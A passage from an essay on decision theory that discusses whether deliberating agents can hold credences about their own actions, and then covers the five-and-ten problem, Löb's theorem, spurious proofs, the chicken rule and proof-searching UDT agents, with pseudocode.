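A defender of the strong thesis could answer that these theories are wrong to use the credences. Levi says this about causal theory and about Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory, which assigns probabilities to all propositions, including those about the agent's acts. Levi thinks Newcomb's problem is not even a proper decision problem. Suppose 99% of people do what the predictor expected. To find the probability of the million given that you take one box, you have to reason backwards from the choice to the prediction, which requires a prior credence about the prediction. If your prior credence that the predictor expects one-boxing is 0.5, that probability is 0.99. If your prior is 0.01, it is only 0.5. Either prior, together with the predictor's reliability, implies a credence about your own choice.

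However, we can avoid this by stating the reliability in the other direction. If we are told that the predictor correctly identifies 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, we have the probabilities that evidential theory needs without a prior. Rabinowicz points out more generally that an agent may have probabilities for consequences given its acts without having any for the acts themselves. The basic Newcomb argument is therefore compatible with the strong thesis, but Skyrms's model of deliberation is not.

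### Options as serious possibilities

Levi calls a proposition a serious possibility if it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. This is weaker than having a probability above 0. If someone tosses a fair coin for ever, the proportion of heads has probability 0 of failing to approach one half, but we need not rule that failure out. Levi's own weak thesis is that every option must be a serious possibility for the agent, and he uses it to argue for the strong thesis:

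1. An act is an option for an agent only if the agent's full beliefs leave open that it will do the act.
2. An agent with credences about its options must be certain that it will choose rationally.
3. So the agent's full beliefs rule out every irrational act, and the only acts left as options are rational ones.
4. The principles of rational choice then have no option to exclude.
5. Principles of rational choice must sometimes exclude an option.
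6. Therefore a deliberating agent should not have credences about its options.

Levi derives the second premise from the betting argument, so the premise is only as well supported as the claim that credences are betting rates. Hájek adds that rational people may have good evidence that they sometimes choose badly. The third step does not follow either. You can be certain that you will choose rationally without knowing which option is rational, and you deliberate to find out. Even if the 5-or-10 program started with the information that it always outputs the better number, it would still have to do its trial runs to learn which number is better.

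Levi might reply that an ideally rational agent would see the answer at once. But as Hájek points out, such an agent would not need to deliberate, so deliberation could not crowd out its predictions.

The first premise is harder to assess because it depends on what makes an act an option. Hájek thinks that if you are certain you will order red, you can still order white, and you can still check that red is the better choice. Schwarz's hiker can take either turning in the same sense. Levi uses a stricter sense, in which an act stops being an option once the agent has ruled it out. That sense fits a person making up their mind, since someone who is already certain usually considers the matter settled. But this doesn't show that a decision procedure can't compare an act it will take with one it is certain it won't take.

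### What counts as a belief, an intention and an agent

The causal theorist James Joyce argues that deliberation requires beliefs about one's own choice. On his account, your confidence that you will decide on A rises as A comes to look better than the alternatives, and you have decided once you are certain. This would be wishful thinking if these were ordinary beliefs, but Joyce, like Ismael, thinks they can make themselves true, so becoming more confident provides the evidence that justifies the confidence. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions.

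Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account of credence in 1926, treated belief as something we adjust to the evidence. In this sense of belief, deliberation produces an intention, and a belief about the action follows from it. Joyce treats the intention itself as partly a belief. Both accounts let a deliberating agent set aside its past record when it makes up its mind. Joyce calls this evidential autonomy.

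Whether an agent can have a credence about its own choice while deliberating also depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose the assistant on your phone predicts your dinner order from your restaurant bookings. If you and the phone together count as one agent, that agent has a credence about your order while you are still choosing, though you alone may not.

In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price ask what "credence" should mean while someone is still thinking. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was the murderer, discovered new evidence at lunch, and is now considering it. We could say that her credence is still 75%, because she remembers the figure, or that it is suspended until she finishes. Hájek had objected that under the strong thesis credences would vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, contrary to the usual rules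 for revising them. Liu and Price answer that anyone who takes time to revise a belief has gaps of this kind.

But Miss Marple has new evidence about the butler, whereas a diner who opens the menu may have learned nothing new about which wine they tend to order. Liu and Price use transparency, an idea developed by the philosopher Richard Moran, to explain why deliberation should suspend the diner's credence. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your own mind. The question about your belief is transparent to a question about the world. In the same way, if someone asks you, while you are deciding, what you are going to do, you think about what to do.

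Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast who keeps predicting that they will order toast the next day and then doesn't. The owner asks whether the guest will have toast today, and also whether the guest expects to order it. For someone who is still deciding, the second question amounts to the first. Hájek found it odd that you should lack credences about your own choice when you have better evidence about it than anyone else. Liu and Price think you do have a special way of knowing what you will do, which is to decide, but that while you are deciding you can't also treat your choice as something to predict.

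Transparency explains well why we don't usually study our habits to find out what we will do. It is less clear that we can't predict our choice from our habits while we deliberate. A guest who has refused toast on six of the last seven mornings could predict that she probably won't order it today and keep reading the menu. Liu and Price can reply that she has briefly stopped deliberating, or is only reporting a stored estimate. But that makes the thesis true only in a strict sense of "deliberating" that excludes the forecast, and the thesis then doesn't limit what a program may keep in memory while it compares its options.

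### When the forecast is bad news

Joyce thinks that reasoning from "I am likely to do A" to "I should do A" is always a fallacy, because the probability of an act doesn't count for or against it. Askell suggests an exception in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* If Bob the rebel enjoys acting against predictions, his own earlier prediction is relevant to what he will enjoy. Liu and Price would say that Bob's reason is that he made the prediction, and that he can remember making it without still believing it. On either account, a self-prediction can be relevant to a choice when the agent cares about the prediction.

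Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek overlooked a more plausible version of the crowding-out thesis because he discussed easy choices, such as which wine to order. Her main example, from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is someone who is considering running a marathon but has kept only 30% of their past exercise resolutions. Believing they will keep this one seems to go against the evidence. But if they believe they will probably give up, it is hard to see how they can sincerely resolve to run.

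Vavova compares this with a marathon that admits runners by lottery, where the person is sure to do the training but has a 30% chance of getting a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. The person deciding whether to run should treat the cases differently, because they control whether they keep their resolution but not whether they win the lottery. Treating a likely failure of will like a losing ticket overlooks that control and may bring about the failure. Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction without eliminating it. A smoker who wants to quit should know how often people fail, because that is a reason to arrange support first.

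She is less sure how to express this in probabilities. One of her suggestions is that the runner may be more confident of success than the 30% record indicates, because free agents are not bound by statistics about their decisions. This seems doubtful, because the runner's earlier resolutions were also up to the runner and 70% of them failed, so the record already reflects free choice. Her distinction between the two marathons works better as a claim about how to use the 30%. The runner can accept the figure and use it to plan training without treating it as a reason to give up.

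### What follows for an agent that has the description

Hájek describes a case that is relevant to an agent with a complete description of its universe. You know a great deal about some agent's situation, options and desires, and you have formed credences about what it will choose. Then you discover that the agent is you. Hájek finds it odd that your credences would suddenly vanish. Liu and Price think you should give them up, because what the agent will do is now for you to decide.

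Suppose the 5-or-10 program reads a complete description, works out that a program in it will output 10, and then recognises that program as itself. If the strong thesis is true, it can't use this result as a belief about its output while it is still deliberating. Even the weak thesis rules this out, since the description makes the output certain. In Levi's version, the program could store the result without contradiction. But if it fully believed the result, outputting 5 would no longer be an option, and it would have nothing to compare with the 10. It could still use any part of the description that left its output open, such as the rule that the universe pays whatever number it outputs.

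The arguments for the strong thesis do not seem good enough to require this. The betting argument depends on a way of measuring belief that does not work when the bet affects the act, and the idleness argument fails for problems like Death in Damascus. Transparency is more persuasive, but it describes how a person approaches a practical question, and a procedure that compares payoffs need not work that way. The weak thesis is more plausible for people, although it too depends on Levi's strict sense of "option".

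If an agent may use the described action as a premise, its decision theory has to specify how. A credence of 0.7 that it will output 10 causes little trouble, because the agent can still consider what is likely if it outputs 5. But if the agent is certain that it will output 10, Jeffrey's theory leaves the value of outputting 5 undefined, because it divides by the probability of that act, which is zero. An agent that reasons by proof instead of probability can still derive conclusions from the assumption that it outputs 5, but its premise that it outputs 10 contradicts that assumption.

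## How proving one's own action spoils the comparison of options

An agent's suppositions can contradict what it knows even if it has not worked out what it will do. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* quotes Drescher's example of an agent that knows it always takes the best option. It can take any of the actions A1, A2, A3 and so on, and the value of each action is its number. The agent has already found that A7 is worth 7. It then considers A6:

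1. Suppose I take A6.
2. I always take an action that is at least as good as every other.
3. A7 is worth 7.
4. So A6 is worth at least 7.

The reasoning is valid and the second and third premises are true, but A6 is worth 6. The premises imply that the agent won't take A6, so adding the assumption that it will produces a contradiction.

Yudkowsky answers that the agent should reason forwards from its output to what would follow, but not backwards to the reasons for it. Someone who watches the agent take A6 can infer that A6 was the best action. In timeless decision theory, the agent cuts the link between its output and those reasons while it evaluates A6, so it doesn't make that inference. Drescher agreed that this avoids the mistake.

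The same trouble arises in formal logic. In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, one participant proposed giving an agent an axiom about its own rationality: if one option implies a payoff and another implies a smaller one, the agent does not take the second. Another participant showed that this leads to a contradiction. In Drescher's example, the agent first proves that it does not take A6. "If I take A6, I get a billion" is then vacuously true. Since a billion is more than A7's payoff of 7, the axiom now implies that the agent does not take A7 either. The second participant concluded that an agent should not use its rule for turning arguments into actions as a premise when finding those arguments.

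### Acts with probability zero

An agent that reasons with probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take option A, then P(O | A) = P(O and A) / P(A) becomes 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this certainty is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. The output of a program with known code is a logical truth. An agent that knows its own code and follows the standard theory is therefore certain of its action and cannot evaluate any other option.

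Real hardware sometimes fails, so we could give every option a small positive probability. The division then works, but the result may be useless. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that almost always takes a bad action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose an agent in the 5-or-10 universe normally takes the 5, and takes the 10 only when it has damage that costs $8 to repair. Given that it takes the 10, it is almost certainly damaged, so it values the 10 at about $2 and takes the 5. Damage is correlated with taking the 10 only because the agent otherwise takes the 5. The agent will never get evidence against its estimate unless something, such as deliberate random exploration, sometimes makes it take the 10 when it is undamaged.

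### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev's 2010 agent uses proofs instead of probabilities. Its algorithm amounts to this:

```
def agent():
    best_action = 1
    best_payoff = None
    for each proof up to the maximum length:
        if it proves "agent() == a implies world() == u":
            if best_payoff is None or u > best_payoff:
                best_action = a
                best_payoff = u
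    return best_action
```

The first two lines of the body set a default action and record that the agent has not yet found a payoff. The loop then goes through every proof up to a fixed length. When a proof links an action to a payoff, the agent keeps the higher of that payoff and the best one so far. After the last proof, it returns the action linked to the highest payoff. The agent never runs its own code, so it avoids the endless simulation described earlier. Quining, a standard technique for writing programs that contain a description of themselves, lets the agent refer to its own code inside the statements.

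In Newcomb's program, the agent finds short proofs that returning 1 implies $1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies $1,000. The agent returns 1, so the statement about returning 2 is vacuously true. Nothing in the algorithm distinguishes that statement from a vacuously true one with an absurd payoff, so it may seem surprising that the agent can rely on such statements.

Suppose that, of the statements the agent has proved, the one with the highest payoff is "agent() == a implies world() == u". The agent then returns a, which makes the "if" part true. If the proof system is sound, the whole statement is also true, so world() returns u. The agent therefore always gets the highest payoff it has found. If it has found a correct proof for the best option, it gets at least that option's payoff.

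The same argument explains why the agent normally can't prove two different payoffs for one option. Suppose it proved that returning 2 implies $1,000 and also that returning 2 implies $500. Together these imply that it does not return 2, so a few more lines would prove that returning 2 implies $5 million. The agent would find that proof and return 2. If the proof system is sound, the agent would then have to receive $5 million, but world() pays only $1,000 for returning 2. So a sound system does not contain both proofs, unless they are so close to the maximum length that the extra lines would not fit.

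One commenter asked why the agent can't go through this argument itself, by noting that it has found $1,000,000 for returning 1 and $1,000 for returning 2, concluding that it will return 1, and then deriving anything it likes from the supposition that it returns 2. To do so, it would first have to rule out finding another proof that returning 2 yields more than $1,000,000. We rule this out by assuming that the proof system is consistent, meaning that it doesn't prove a contradiction. But according to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for this kind of reasoning cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that traces the agent's whole search could also rule it out, but that proof is too long for the agent to find.

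### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant's agent is in the universe that pays whatever number the agent outputs. In the notation used here, the two programs are:

```
def agent():
    for each proof up to the maximum length:
        if it proves "(agent() == 5 implies world() == x)
                  and (agent() == 10 implies world() == y)"
                  for some x greater than y:
            return 5
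    return 10

def world():
    return agent()
```

The payoffs x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the 5 if it can prove that the 5 is better, and otherwise takes the 10. The 5 is not better, but if the maximum proof length is large enough, the agent finds a valid proof and takes the 5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem is:

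□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. In a sound system, that conditional is true for every statement P, but the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Such sentences exist for the same reason that programs can describe themselves. Assume that the system proves □P → P.

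1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system proves "if L is provable, then P". It can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable. Hence it proves P.
2. The system can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
3. Combining this with □P → P, it proves "if L is provable, then P".
4. That is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It can check this proof, so it proves that L is provable, and step 3 then gives it P.

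Now let P be the statement "if agent() returns 5, world() returns 5, and if agent() returns 10, world() returns 0". This is how the agent ends up with the 5:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so the agent returns 5.
2. World() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
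4. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, and the system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. The agent finds a proof and returns 5.

The proof system has not made a mistake, because P is true. The agent does return 5, and "if agent() returns 10, world() returns 0" is true because the agent does not return 10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking won't correct the agent's error, because the proof leads the agent to take the 5, and taking the 5 makes the proof valid.

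The LessWrong post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives a simpler version. An agent can drink coffee, which is worth 1, or do something fatal, which is worth −100. It follows the rule "if I can prove that I will do the fatal thing, I do it; otherwise I drink coffee". A proof that it will do the fatal thing would make it do so, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that it will, and it does. The rule is obviously bad, since a proof that you will do something is not a reason to do it. The five-and-ten agent follows much the same rule, but its comparison of payoffs makes the flaw harder to see.

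People can also have strange beliefs about what they would do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who is certain to take $10 and thinks they would take $5 only if they were blind. This belief does no harm, because the person still ranks the $5 lower. The five-and-ten agent's absurd belief is about the better option, so it keeps the agent from taking that option.

### Which search rules are vulnerable

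Slepnev's agent would take the 10 in the same universe. It finds the easy proof that returning 10 implies a payoff of 10, so the highest payoff it finds is at least 10. It then receives that payoff, which it can do only by returning 10.

The decisive difference is what the agent does after it finds a proof in favour of the 5. Demski and Garrabrant's agent returns 5 if it finds one suitable proof, whatever else it could prove, so step 1 of the derivation needs no assumption about other proofs. Slepnev's agent searches to the end and would return 10 instead if it found a higher payoff for the 10. To prove that it will return 5, it would have to prove that its search finds no such payoff, and it can't do that without assuming consistency. So it cannot prove the conditional that Löb's theorem requires.

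Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, also distinguishes agents that compare options from agents that look for one that is good enough. An agent of the second kind might take any option it can prove is worth at least 7. It needs only one conditional, and it makes the "if" part true by taking the option. In the 5-or-10 universe it can't take the 5, because the statement "if I take the 5, I get at least 7" would then be false. Fallenstein also describes an agent with a fallback option, which takes another option only if it can prove the other one is better. If the fallback is the 10 and the alternative is the 5, this agent works like Demski and Garrabrant's and fails for the same reason. So the problem isn't limited to agents that look for the best option.

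If the proof limit is very short, the five-and-ten agent may not reach the spurious proof, in which case it takes the 10 by default. But a short limit is bad for Slepnev's agent, which may miss the correct proof about the 10 and settle for the 5, even without finding a spurious proof.

The order in which an agent searches for proofs matters if it stops at the first one it finds. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for any proof linking both options to payoffs, then takes the option with the higher payoff. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10 in the simple universe, where the correct proof is very short. But another universe can behave in exactly the same way and be much harder to predict. The correct proof is then longer, while a spurious proof may stay short because it can leave out the complicated part.

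*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly how the search order affects one kind of agent. For each option, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the option with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favour of the option later in its list. The agent can consult an idealised device that reports whether a statement is provable, so the length of proofs is unlimited. The correct conditionals are therefore always available, but the agent can still go wrong.

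Put the 10 after the 5 in the agent's list. Benson-Tilsen's theorem then implies that the agent takes the 5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the 10 is below 5 and also below the first payoff it tests for the 5. Some cases are:

| First payoff tested for the 5 | First payoff tested for the 10 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the first case, suppose it were provable that the agent does not take the 10. Then "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" would be provable too. The agent would test that payoff first, record 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and take the 5. So if it is provable that the agent does not take the 10, it does not take it. By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that the agent does not take the 10. The derivation depends on the agent knowing its search order. Without some such difference between the options, swapping the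 5 and the 10 in the argument would also prove that the agent takes the 10, a contradiction.

In the last case, a proof that the agent does not take the 10 would make the agent record a payoff of 10 for that option. The agent would then take the 10, even if another option tied with it, so a sound system contains no such proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that testing the highest possible payoff first for every option is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule, because the agent takes any option it can prove it won't take.

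Soares and Fallenstein present an agent that starts with the best outcome and returns the first option that it can prove leads there. This works when the agent evaluates its own options, for the reason just given, but it can fail when the same search evaluates another program. Suppose High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1, and the program always outputs Low. The system can prove that the program does not output Med, and can therefore prove "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If the search tries Med before High, it recommends Med. The program's output does not depend on the search, so nothing prevents the spurious proof.

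### A supplier of valid but harmful proofs

Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs could mislead an agent like Slepnev's. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, then constructed a case where this happens in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The proof-searching agents are meant to formalise updateless decision theory (UDT).

In this construction, a separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof, so the agent does not search for one itself. If the proof is valid and shows that taking some action leads to a payoff of u and not taking it leads to at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides in some other way. The payoff is 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 if it does anything else.

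Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it does not take action 1, it gets at most 5". Q searches through all proofs until it finds one of X, then gives it to the agent. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, and the agent checks it and takes action 1. The agent then gets 5, which makes the first half of X true and the second half vacuously true. The system can prove all this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that the worse action is best, and takes that action.

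Vladimir_Nesov explained in the comments that Q is dangerous because it ignores natural proofs. An ordinary search would accept a proof that another action yields 10. Q discards that proof and keeps searching for a specific other proof, which is enough to make that other proof exist. Checking that a supplied proof is valid therefore does not protect the agent from whoever chose it.

Slepnev adds that a designer could create a similar problem by accident. Suppose the universe must do a long calculation before it returns the payoff of 10. The natural proof must go through the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it, because the spurious proof concerns a branch of the program that never runs. A search that starts with actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious one. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the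 right action for the wrong reason.

It is less clear whether one can design a universe that forces an agent that tries proofs in order of length to find a spurious proof first. One commenter made several attempts, but Slepnev found gaps in the arguments, and the commenter withdrew some of them. In one attempt, the universe behaved the same way for every agent, so the attempt did not show that this agent's way of choosing was at fault.

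Another commenter suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random, since no valid proof could then rule an action out. Slepnev replied that this becomes difficult when a universe contains several copies of the agent, as Newcomb's program does. If all copies use the same random event, the programmer has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each copy has its own random event, a random change in one reveals nothing about the others. Demski and Garrabrant point out that uncertainty about the situation often doesn't remove the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for the case in which it does.

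### Imagining a substitute agent

Another proposal is for the agent to suppose something about a different program rather than something false about itself. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives one version, in which the agent numbers its decisions. To evaluate an option in a numbered decision, the agent considers a copy of itself that is identical except that it takes that option as soon as it reaches that decision. If the agent can prove that one of these copies does best, it takes that copy's option.

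This solves the five-and-ten problem. One copy takes the 10 and gets 10, and the other takes the 5 and gets 5. Because each copy actually takes its option, neither conditional is vacuously true, and it doesn't matter what the original agent can prove about its own output. The trial runs of the simple 5-or-10 program work similarly.

Newcomb's problem is harder. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box by running its own copy of the agent's original code. If the agent imagines a substitute only in the place where it acts, the predictor still runs the original. The opaque box then contains the same amount for both substitutes, and the one that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor's copy gives the same output, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent instead imagines the substitute in both places, it takes one box and gets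 $1,000,000.

The agent therefore has to know every place where a substitute belongs. Slepnev's agent can sometimes find these places by itself. If world() contains a differently written program that provably returns the same value as agent(), the agent uses this fact in its proofs. Vladimir_Nesov calls an agent's influence on a fixed program through such logical connections "ambient control". Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that when the payoff depends only on the action, an agent could get correct results by considering other programs. He studies suppositions about the agent's actual output because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their copies by deduction.

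A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that substitution brings back a barrier between the decision process and the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that anyone who solves a decision problem by trying different agents in it has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, which is most of the work of solving it. Substitution is a good answer when someone has marked the hole, as in the 5-or-10 universe. It does not help an agent that has only a complete description of the universe and must find the holes itself.

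### True conditionals that mislead

In the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post, one participant imagined replacing the proof search with a function that gives a probability to every logical statement, which the agent would use to calculate expected payoffs. This better source of beliefs might seem to solve the problem. One could try to test such functions by checking how much probability they give to false statements.

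The participant then described a function that passes this test and still misleads the agent. World() pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. The function gives a probability of 99% to each of these statements:

- If agent() returns 1, world() returns 1.
- If agent() returns 2, world() returns 5.

Suppose the function puts the remaining 1% on a payoff of 5 for the first action and 1 for the second. Returning 1 then has an expected payoff of 1.04, and returning 2 has an expected payoff of 4.96. The agent returns 2, so the first statement is vacuously true and the second is true in the ordinary way. The function assigned high probability only to true statements, yet the agent received 995 less than it would have by returning 1. The first statement would have been false if the agent had returned 1, but the function's probabilities led the agent to return 2.

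Drescher raised a similar worry about agents with coherent subjective probabilities, and suggested that a further criterion might be needed. Slepnev responded to the example by distinguishing true statements from provable ones. A short proof that returning 1 implies a payoff of 1,000 would have protected the 2010 agent. But Q's proof was also valid, so provability is not enough either.

A misleading conditional can be provable even when the agent's action is not. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that returns 1 if Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for whole numbers, proves that returning 1 yields 10. Otherwise the agent returns 2. Returning 2 yields 5, while returning 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not.

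Mathematicians generally accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the agent's choice doesn't affect this, so returning 1 looks better. But the agent returns 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so pays 10. In that case, Peano arithmetic could also check the agent's search and prove that the agent returns 1. It would then prove that the universe pays 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if the agent returns 1, it gets 0".

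The agent therefore never finds the proof it is looking for. It returns 2 and gets 5. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the agent won't return 1, because that would again amount to proving its own consistency. So the misleading conditional comes from treating the act as evidence about mathematics, not from a proof of the agent's action. Drescher's agent similarly treats taking A6 as evidence that A6 is valuable.

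These agents satisfy the weakest version of the modelling demand, since the statements they rely on do not contradict the complete description of their universe. For an agent that takes the 5, "if agent() returns 10, world() returns 0" is true under that description, but it would be equally true with any other payoff in place of 0. An agent therefore cannot use agreement with the description to determine which payoff to assign to an option it does not take, and it can make a bad choice even if all its premises agree with the description.

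## Rules that keep the action unproved until it is taken

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the 5 because its proof system can prove that it will not take the 10. One remedy is to build agents for which no such proof can exist while they are choosing. The chicken rule does this by making an agent take any action that its proof system proves it will not take.

Suppose an agent follows the rule and its proof system proves that it will not take the 10. The agent learns of the proof and takes the 10, so the system has proved something false. A sound system contains no such proof, so the agent never has to act on the rule. The program described earlier, which makes any prediction about itself false, works similarly, but here the prediction comes from the agent's own proof system.

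### An agent with a halting oracle

To follow the rule strictly, an agent has to learn of every proof about its action, but no ordinary search can check infinitely many proofs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a program will ever stop. The agent can ask the oracle about a program that searches for a proof of a given statement and stops when it finds one. It then learns whether its proof system, S (for example, Peano arithmetic), proves the statement.

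The agent knows its own code and the code of world(), and it works in three steps:

1. For each action, it asks whether S proves that it will not take that action. If so, it takes the action at once.
2. For each action a, it finds a payoff u such that S proves "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u". If some action has no such payoff, it gives up.
3. It returns the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

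Slepnev shows in two lemmas that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's program, where returning 1 means taking the opaque box and returning 2 means taking both. According to the first lemma, S proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies a payoff of $1,000. Like the short proof given earlier, both proofs use only the code of world(), so they don't depend on how the agent works.

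According to the second lemma, if S is sound, it proves no payoff for either action other than those in the first lemma. Suppose S also proved that returning 1 implies $42. The two payoffs for returning 1 contradict each other, so S would prove that the agent does not return 1. In step 1, the agent would then take an action that S had proved it would not take, so S would be unsound.

Step 1 never applies, step 2 finds $1,000,000 and $1,000, and step 3 returns 1. The predictor's copy also returns 1, so the agent receives the million. Slepnev's 2010 agent took one box too, but because it had no oracle, it needed a limit on the length of proofs, and nothing in the problem determines that limit.

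The agent's action is still a mathematical fact. S cannot prove it by tracing the agent's run, because the run depends on the oracle's answers. If the oracle answers yes, S can confirm the answer by checking the proof. If it answers no, S would have to prove that some statement has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so S would also be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But an outside observer using a stronger system that proves S sound, such as standard set theory when S is Peano arithmetic, can go through both lemmas and prove that the agent returns 1. The complete description of the universe therefore contains the action, even though the agent's own system cannot derive it.

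Since S does not prove that the agent won't return 2, assuming that it does leads to no contradiction in S. Each option therefore gets a consistent set of consequences, even though only one option matches the description. A commenter on Slepnev's post at first thought this might solve the general problem of reasoning about actions not taken, but then became less optimistic. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse would give the same result, but, as with the substitute agents described earlier, this requires first knowing every place where the agent appears.

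### Versions that need no oracle

A real program can check only a limited number of proofs, but it only has to avoid predicting its own action until it acts, so Vladimir_Nesov proposed a finite version of the rule. Suppose the intended proofs, which link each option to its proper payoff, are known to be at most L long. The agent tries proofs in order of length and needs N steps to reach all the intended ones. Before comparing payoffs, it runs the proof search for M steps, where M is larger than N. If it finds a proof in those steps that it won't take some action, it takes that action.

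M has to be large enough to cover proofs slightly longer than 2L. Suppose the intended proofs in Newcomb's program are at most 1,000 symbols long, and the agent could find a proof, also within 1,000 symbols, that returning 1 implies a payoff of 0. Combined with the intended proof that returning 1 implies $1,000,000, this would prove that the agent does not return 1, in about 2,000 symbols plus a few more lines. If the guard covers 2,100 symbols, the agent would find the combined proof and return 1, so the system would be unsound. A sound system therefore has no spurious proof of 1,000 symbols or fewer for this option. The proof that traces the agent's run does not trigger the rule, because it has to include all M guarded steps and is too long.

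The designer has to know L in advance, which may be difficult. A commenter pointed out that the guard is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could also lengthen proofs about the agent. Vladimir_Nesov agreed that this is possible. It causes no trouble in Newcomb's program, since the intended proofs don't depend on what is inside agent().

In another version, which Slepnev proposed, the agent finds L for itself:

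```
def agent():
    search for proofs of "agent() == a implies world() == u"
        until there is at least one for every action a
    L = the length of the longest proof found
    for each proof shorter than 10**L:
        if it proves "agent() != a" for some action a:
            return a
    return the action with the highest u found
```

Here the agent accepts the first payoffs it finds, and only then applies the chicken rule to all proofs shorter than 10^L. Suppose it is in the 5-or-10 universe and its first search finds a spurious proof that returning 10 implies a payoff of 0. A proof has to state what it proves, so L is probably larger than the length of the code of world(). The intended proof that returning 10 implies a payoff of 10 easily fits within 10^L. Together the two proofs show that the agent does not return 10. The agent finds this in its second search and therefore returns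 10, which cannot happen if the proof system is sound.

The same argument rules out a spurious payoff for returning 5. The first search must therefore find a payoff of 5 for returning 5 and 10 for returning 10. The second search finds nothing, and the agent returns 10. So the agent does not return 5, but every proof of this is at least 10^L symbols long.

A guard only slightly longer than L is enough to catch a spurious proof that begins by showing that the agent won't take the option. The larger guard of 10^L also catches proofs that conflict with a somewhat longer intended proof, but it is far too large to use in practice. If L is 100, the agent has to check proofs with up to 10^100 symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method can also fail in a universe with a long calculation, like the one described earlier, if the intended proof doesn't fit within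 10^L symbols.

### An unpredictable action with predictable consequences

An agent that could prove nothing about its action would have no way to choose. In the earlier game, two copies of the same program each receive $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. Because their code is the same, each copy can prove that the other will make the same choice. It can therefore prove "if I cooperate, so does my twin, and I get $1,000,000" and "if I defect, so does my twin, and I get $1,000". It compares the two payoffs and cooperates.

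For this to work, "I cooperate" and "I defect" must both stay unproved. If the agent could prove that it cooperates, it could also prove any payoff for defecting. Vladimir_Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean that the agent can't prove whether the event happens, but can prove what happens if it takes a particular action. In this sense, each twin controls the other's choice without causing it.

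Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, analyzed two agents that are formulas of arithmetic and follow the chicken rule. Each receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 2 and the other agent −1. Nisan proved that the agents' actions match. Each can therefore prove that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0, so both cooperate. The agents cooperate only if they can prove that cooperating yields more, and otherwise defect. Because this treats the two actions differently, Nisan needed a separate proof that the agents still reach the better outcome when the actions swap roles in the game.

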